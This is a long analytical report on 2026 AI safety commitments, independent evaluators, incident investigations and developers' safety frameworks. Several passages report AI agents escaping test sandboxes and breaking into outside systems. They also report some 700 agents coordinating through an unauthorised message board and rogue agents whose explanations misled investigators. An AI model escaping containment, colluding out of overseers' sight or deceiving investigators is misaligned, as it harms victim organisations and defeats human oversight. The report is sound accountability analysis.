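Ten companies signed, according to the list from the Canadian prime minister's office in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed too. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, but this is probably a mistake, because the German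 agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists Japan as a participant but not a signatory.

Britain also took part, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's help, but the country was not on the list. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but according to BetaKit, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The call remains open to new signatories.

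ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the promises. Developers agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for these evaluations, covering loss of control over a model and malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. This goes further than the White House accord, in which the auditor reports to the company's own board. Agents that break out of a sandbox would fall under loss of control, but the framework hasn't been written yet, so it isn't clear whether evaluators will examine the sandbox as well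 as the model.

Signatories agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. This addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it detected an intruder but couldn't tell whose agent it was. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, so a warning system could let a victim describe an attack to all three at once and ask whose agent was responsible. But the signatories promised only to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. A victim of Google's or Meta's agents would get no help from it unless those companies joined.

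ABC Color reports that developers promised to establish mechanisms for interrupting their models. BetaKit reports a stronger commitment, to shut down their systems when things go wrong. The difference is large in practice because OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation in June and decided not to, and a mechanism alone wouldn't have changed that decision. A useful commitment would name the events that trigger a shutdown and the person who has to order it.

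In return, governments promised to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage. The channels could matter for internal tests, where an employee may be the only person outside the responsible team who knows that an agent got out.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the declaration's contents when Global News interviewed him, but he expects it to fail because no regulator will follow it up. His criticism also applies to the White House accord. The missing timetable is the more immediate weakness of the Paris declaration, since without one nobody can say that a company is late. None of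 the promises had come due by 4 December, because none had a deadline.

### Did companies sign the Dumfries House Principles?

King Charles III invited about 60 people from the technology industry to Dumfries House in Scotland in mid-September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes relations between Europe and the United States, then ran confidential discussions that led to ten principles. It launched them on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

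Reports of the launch differ on what the companies did. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that leading firms "agreed" the principles. An Associated Press story, WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, reports only that company representatives were present when the foundation published them. The National reports that executives attended a reception to launch principles they had "forged".

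IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) is worded like a launch announcement and is the closest thing to the foundation's own account. It describes the confidential discussions and quotes supporters, including George Osborne of OpenAI, but doesn't mention signatures or list signatories. Signed declarations usually come with a list, as the Paris call did, so the omission is evidence against a formal signing. It doesn't rule one out, and the BBC may have had better information. The accounts do indicate that companies helped shape the principles and sent people to the launch. Demis Hassabis spoke in favour of the principles there, but he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, so his support is not necessarily a corporate commitment.

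The companies' joint promises to governments matter little for agent controls. 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа*, which draws on a report by Agence France-Presse, describes the framework of 10 principles as non-binding. IT-Online adds that it isn't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. The principles call for rigorous testing before deployment, international "red lines", especially on biological weapons, and more investment in ways to detect, measure and limit risks. They also reserve certain final decisions for people, such as whether to take a life, impose a sentence or refuse medical treatment, but none of these covers a coding agent deleting a company's records.

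One sentence in the principles could still help the victim of a break-in: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." After the disclosures of 2026, a break-in by an agent under test is foreseeable. A company that expected one and failed to prevent it might escape the December wording of the White House promise, but it would bear responsibility under this principle. Unlike the White House accord, the principle also covers businesses that run agents they didn't build. The principle gives no guidance on how to divide the responsibility between developer and deployer.

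Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice, by making clear who is accountable at each stage and being equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. Britain was due to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027.

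### How the three compare

| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and six others | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch; accounts differ on signing |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | None reported as signing |
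| Closest promise on agents | Models will not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Means to interrupt models; warnings about losses of control | People stay in control; testing before deployment |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, all pending | None | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None known | None stated | None; non-binding |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris call. They could meet both commitments by asking the auditor they hire for the White House to prepare a version of the findings that they can publish in the Paris repository. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made no comparable promise to publish, so the two companies with the best-documented break-ins may disclose more than their rivals. That could discourage others from signing, since publishing weaknesses makes a company look worse than keeping them private.

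The White House accord is the most useful of the three for judging whether companies keep their promises, because it has dates and a promise about access. But it leaves the choice of controls to each signatory, and the accounts of the Paris call and the Dumfries principles mention no specific infrastructure control except a means of interrupting a model. A company could keep all three sets of promises and still run its agents with broad network access and long-lived credentials, provided it monitored them and nothing went wrong.

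### Joint statements that ask others to act

The same companies also signed two joint statements on cybersecurity that place few duties on themselves. On 27 August, dozens of companies published an open letter entitled "A call for collective action on cyber defense" (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*). Better defences would help protect computer systems from attack and make it harder for a stray agent to get in, but they leave the work to the organisations that agents might reach, whereas containment is the developer's responsibility.

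The encryption statement of 2 December is similar. Arab News reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle backed US government guidance urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand both future quantum computers and today's machines. The National Security Agency had just disclosed that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current systems. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new theoretical way to attack mathematical problems that encryption relies on, though nobody could yet use it in practice. US agencies judged that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, and the task force and the six accord companies repeated this assessment when they met the next day.

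In the statement, the companies promised only to support organisations and governments in replacing the old cryptographic methods. The banks, agencies and software makers that use those methods have to replace them, and British and US officials want large organisations to finish by the start of 2031. The change will eventually matter for agents, because the identity tokens and secure connections that limit what they can do on other systems also depend on cryptography. An agent that could forge a token would get past a permission check without stealing a valid one.

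## Who checks that the controls are in place?

Under the White House accord, six companies promised to hire an external auditor, but it doesn't specify how much that auditor may see. Outsiders can check a developer's controls by working inside the company, investigating after an incident, testing a rival's systems, or auditing against a technical standard. By 4 December 2026, Anthropic had given one outside group broad access, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four groups.

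| Way of checking | Access | Independence | Publication | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | At best, close to an employee's | The company chooses them and sometimes pays them | Varies from company approval to no veto, with redactions | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Investigation after an incident | Detailed records of one episode | The company invites the investigators and can set the terms | Can produce a detailed public report | Incidents that nobody finds or discloses |
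| Mutual testing | Usually a rival's model, without its infrastructure | The testers compete with the company under test | Each company can report on the other | Faults in sandboxes, networks and staff decisions |
| Audit against a standard | Whatever evidence the standard requires | The audited company usually pays | Often only a certificate | Weaknesses the standard omits and later changes |

### Embedded evaluators and the essay of 12 September

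An embedded evaluator is an outside expert with lasting, employee-like access to an AI developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. The essay proposes slowing AI progress, and Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to do so.

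He also argues that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This is the best argument for using them to check infrastructure controls. A tester who receives only a finished model would never learn that OpenAI's staff had let an evaluation continue after the alert in June, but someone who reads the alerts and internal discussions that staff see might question that decision.

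Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company could therefore pick a lenient evaluator or decline to invite a strict one back.

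Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

### Is Accenture independent enough?

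On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the testing of models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

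On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings. The worry is that an evaluator with other contracts to protect may soften its report or avoid examining areas where it expects to find problems.

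Accenture's position is weakest on the second condition. It makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when clients trust AI products enough to use them. Anthropic presents that experience as an advantage, since Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice, but it can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. A fixed fee would meet the letter's condition on payment, but a firm that hopes to renew its contract may still see a harsh report as a commercial risk.

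In its announcement, Anthropic addresses part of this objection. It says the work is important and urgent enough to fund directly for now, but that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Urgency is a fair reason for a temporary arrangement, but "eventually" doesn't specify when it should end. Anthropic also says that independent evaluators do not reduce its accountability for safety. On 15 October, it set out four requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Clubic reports that Anthropic defines independence as having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the team within Faculty that does the work may be less able to.

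METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says it does not accept payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees to continue. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the objection about funding but not the one about personal ties, which are hard to avoid because the field is small and people qualified to inspect a developer often know its staff.

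### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, though it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the need is strong enough. METR keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

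Most of these exclusions do little to hinder checks of infrastructure controls. An evaluator can find out whether a sandbox blocks internet access without knowing how the model inside it is built. The exception for legally privileged information could be a bigger problem. After a break-in, a company's lawyers may direct the internal inquiry, and some of the most useful accounts of what went wrong could then be withheld from the evaluator.

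METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that a redaction is excessive without revealing the redacted content. These terms followed a dispute over editorial control. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

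Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but make it harder for staff to speak frankly. In a proposal published the day before Anthropic announced the terms, METR asks for private interviews with staff.

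Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Only the third tier, which includes METR, gives employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second's. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, which it had announced first, did not yet have the access that Amodei's essay describes.

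Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show what difference access can make. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic did not redact anything, but the reviewers had little to compare its claims with. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement is better evidence of METR's independence than a clause in its contract. However, the review covered how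 far AI speeds up AI research, so it does not show whether Anthropic's sandboxes work.

Giving outside organisations access also creates a security risk. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation with deep access to several developers would be a valuable target, so its credentials should be narrow and short-lived, as an agent's should be.

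### OpenAI's four pilots fall short of Altman's pledge

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

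Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training and share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying the company makes it an awkward choice to examine OpenAI.

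Publication rights differ too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects against reporting rumours as fact, but it could exclude an engineer's account of a decision that nobody wrote down. Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

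The blogger considers all four evaluators credible but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge of 12 September. The engagements are short, and the evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal Slack discussions or speak freely to whomever they choose. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They may resent their dismissal, but the published terms support their main point.

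The agreements may well satisfy the White House accord, but Altman promised much more than the accord calls for. As of 4 December, he had not delivered employee-like access. ITPro reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with further embedded work to follow. The most relevant part for infrastructure controls may be METR's broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI had agreed to it only in preliminary terms and had not settled its scope.

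On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators be one of five elements of a US law on frontier AI. The law would no longer leave the matter to each company.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators look for problems in a company's ordinary work, while investigators try to reconstruct a known failure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the records. They spent six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

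METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to InfoQ, roughly 700 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, so a second control failed in addition to the one on internet access. This matters for sandbox design because the agents achieved together what none could have managed alone, and a network limit that covers only outside addresses would leave the channel between them open.

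According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted the researchers to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity went on for two months. The researchers wrote 91 pages on that week, while OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period in less depth. The decision in June to let the evaluation continue fell outside that week, so the independent account explains the agents' behaviour much better than it explains the choices of the people in charge.

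There was also far too much material for three people to read. They considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they found such agents unreliable for this work. They did not notice the model lying but were not confident that they would have caught it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the bigger problem was that the AI analysis often accepted the rogue agents' own explanations. Having another developer's model read the material as well would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though that model might have accepted the explanations just as readily. With more time, people could have checked more of the original records themselves.

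METR had proposed a more demanding investigation in July. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents tried to deceive people. Investigators should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which requires access to the training data and the ability to run the models. Much of this concerns why a model misbehaved. An inquiry into infrastructure controls also has to examine network settings, alerts and staff decisions, and it can be finished even if nobody works out why the model acted as it did.

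### A longer investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth serious incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken out of a test in January, and announced that METR would investigate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the first agreement was to run for eight weeks, until early November, unless the two agreed to extend it. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with METR.

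Investigators benefit from access beyond the known incidents because a company's own search can miss some. Anthropic left a set of test sessions out of its first review and found the January case only when it identified those sessions in August. The case took about seven months to find, longer than any of the other three. An investigator confined to the first three incidents would have had no reason to look at those sessions.

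Investigators cannot examine an incident that remains secret. According to the same article, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that claim yet, but if the number is even roughly right, METR's detailed report covers a small and unusually visible share of the incidents.

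Checks can also begin before anything goes wrong. In 2026, researchers tested the internal monitoring of agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in separate three-week exercises and found weaknesses at both.

### Can a rival do the checking?

In the summer of 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had released. They published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models so that the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved.

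Anthropic used simulated situations to test whether OpenAI's models would assist misuse, flatter users or undermine oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than Anthropic's models did, while o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the highest-priority instructions. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

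The exercise showed that competitors could exchange access and publish unflattering results about each other. All those results concerned model-level safeguards, and neither company inspected the other's sandboxes, network limits or credentials. Relaxing the outer safeguards made sense for studying a model, but it removed some of the relevant controls from the test.

In September 2026, press reports described a binding agreement on mutual testing. Binding terms would make it harder for a company to withdraw after a bad result. The agreement's value for agent controls depends on whether it covers agents with their tools or only the models. If it covers only models, a rival could show that a model tends to look for ways out of a test but would not learn whether the developer's sandbox would stop it.

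The companies could check their sandboxes too, by exchanging tests. Anthropic could write a set of escape attempts for OpenAI to run in its own sandbox while an independent evaluator watches to confirm the results, and OpenAI could do the same for Anthropic. Each company would benefit from the other's experience without seeing the other's network.

### Scoring a sandbox against a standard

An audit against a technical standard checks whether a system meets written requirements. Such an audit would suit the failures of 2026 if, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues, they were failures of engineering. LeCun did not sign the scientists' October letter on containment standards, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. But his diagnosis also supports good audits, because auditors are better equipped to find an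 open network connection than to judge a model's motives.

A standard could divide a sandbox into seven layers and give each one a strength score from 0, for no effective control, to 4, for the strongest. The highest possible total is then 28. Suppose an auditor scores two invented sandboxes:

| Layer | Sandbox A | Sandbox B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host machine | 4 | 3 |
| Network limits | 0 | 3 |
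| Permissions | 4 | 3 |
| Credentials | 3 | 3 |
| Human approval | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 |
| Ability to stop the agent | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **21** | **21** |

Both score 21 out of 28, or 75%, but an agent in Sandbox A can contact any address on the internet. Anthropic's break-ins began with an open connection of this kind. If the operator of Sandbox A improves its monitoring from 3 to 4, its total rises to 22, higher than Sandbox B's, even though the connection is still open. Adding the scores treats a point in one layer as a substitute for a point in another. This is sometimes partly right, since good monitoring and a fast way to stop the agent can limit the harm from a weak network rule. But excellent protection of the host machine does not help the owner of a website that the agent attacks.

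Using the lowest score instead would expose the problem in Sandbox A, but it can also mislead. A sandbox with no outside connections, no credentials and only disposable files could score 0 for human approval without much danger, because the agent has little to ask permission for. An auditor should therefore report all seven scores and say which layers matter most for the task. For example, a strong network limit matters far more in a test of a model's hacking ability than human approval does for a tool that summarises documents offline.

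An auditor should base each score on attempts to break out of the environment rather than on design documents. Judged by their designs alone, Anthropic's tests might have earned a 4 for network limits and OpenAI's sandbox a 3, but agents reached the internet from both.

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an audited standard for AI agents on which some insurers base their policies. Besides containment, it covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A customer choosing an agent needs to know about all of these, but a single certificate, like a single total, doesn't show how the agent did on each. The buyer should also ask for the results on network access and credentials.

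Insurance gives AIUC-1 one advantage over an ordinary paid audit. An insurer that covers an agent loses money if the agent causes damage, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment. That incentive is weaker for harm the policy doesn't cover. The standard's owner also benefits when more companies seek certification.

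## How do the joint promises compare with company safety frameworks and with law?

Auditors hired under the White House accord will need standards to check companies against, but the accord's own minimum standards are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, the most detailed standards are in the companies' safety frameworks, the written policies that tie a model's capabilities or risks to required safeguards. Laws in the European Union and California apply to the same companies and carry fines. Most of these frameworks and laws were designed for catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or for models that are about to go on sale. The break-ins of 2026 often fall outside the rules because they did far less damage and happened during tests.

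### Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It sets four thresholds. One covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new kinds. A third covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up, and none of the four covers skill at breaking into computers.

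For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally."

Most of the infrastructure controls relevant to sabotage are in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage. As the risk grows, the argument would probably rest on restricting what the systems can reach, reviewing their code and monitoring their use inside the company. At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to publish Risk Reports describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the recommendation, but does not guarantee it.

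Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for making a long pause depend on what rivals do, but a poor one for making sandboxing depend on it, because checking that a test has no internet connection takes little effort and doesn't let rivals get ahead.

The Risk Reports are the part of the policy most relevant to the failures of 2026. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those it has already reported, including any that do large-scale research with full autonomy. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to the description or track and report any noteworthy change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on sandboxes in training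 and evaluations, on programs that block actions by internally deployed models, and on the review before internal deployment. Anthropic's promise about its sandboxes is therefore weak, because it may loosen one if it reports the change, and it cannot report a configuration error that nobody has found.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results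 were safe. The accord is stricter here because its auditor has to assess whether the controls work.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the text, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, beginning with the rewrite that withdrew its earlier pledge to pause. Most of the later edits were small, and a policy on a fast-changing technology ought to change. Still, an auditor would have to determine which version applied on the day something went wrong.

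Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause development whenever it sees fit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January so that it could meet a higher standard of safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

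### Anthropic crosses a threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

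The two statements are compatible because the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

But some duties depend on a particular model. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed this threshold. For other reports, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and that review may be private. On a literal reading, the company could cross the threshold through its rate of progress without having a model that triggers the full review. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when Zinner wrote, two days after the filing.

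One measure planned for this threshold, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", would help with agents that escape. Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical AI development, and AI systems would search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Such logs could make it quicker to find a break-in like the one in January 2026, which Anthropic took about seven months to notice. Less capable models had already reached outside systems, so the logs were needed however fast research was going.

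### What triggers safeguards at OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a threshold for hacking. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each category has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

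In 2026, OpenAI applied the higher cybersecurity level for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that level. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

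The agents entered Hugging Face four weeks before the August announcement. At that time OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical, so the framework's strictest duties did not apply to the tests that went wrong. A capability threshold also depends on tests to show when a model has crossed it, and a developer already needs a secure sandbox for those tests.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, covers some agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially extend what its models can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, considers its treatment of misalignment inside the company much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. It also criticizes the framework for not specifying how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard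 works. This second criticism applies more directly to sandboxes. OpenAI already had a sandbox in July, so requiring proof that it held would have been more useful than just requiring a sandbox.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This structure resembles the internal team and board committee in the White House accord, so OpenAI may need to add little beyond the external auditor. Changes to the framework go through the same people. The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

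OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which a rival without such a rule could avoid. Two weeks later, the post on Astra still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2.

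OpenAI's November account of its practices instead assigns safeguards to stages of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This approach suits agents better, because a model in training gets a sandbox whatever level it has reached. But a description of current practice is easier to change than a framework, so writing the same arrangement into the revised framework would help an auditor more.

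Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's. Its third version, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google must make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it. For advanced AI research capabilities, Google must also make one before large-scale use inside the company. The framework would probably not require a safety case before a single test, since that is not large-scale use. Google's own governance bodies judge the safety case, and Google can revise the framework.

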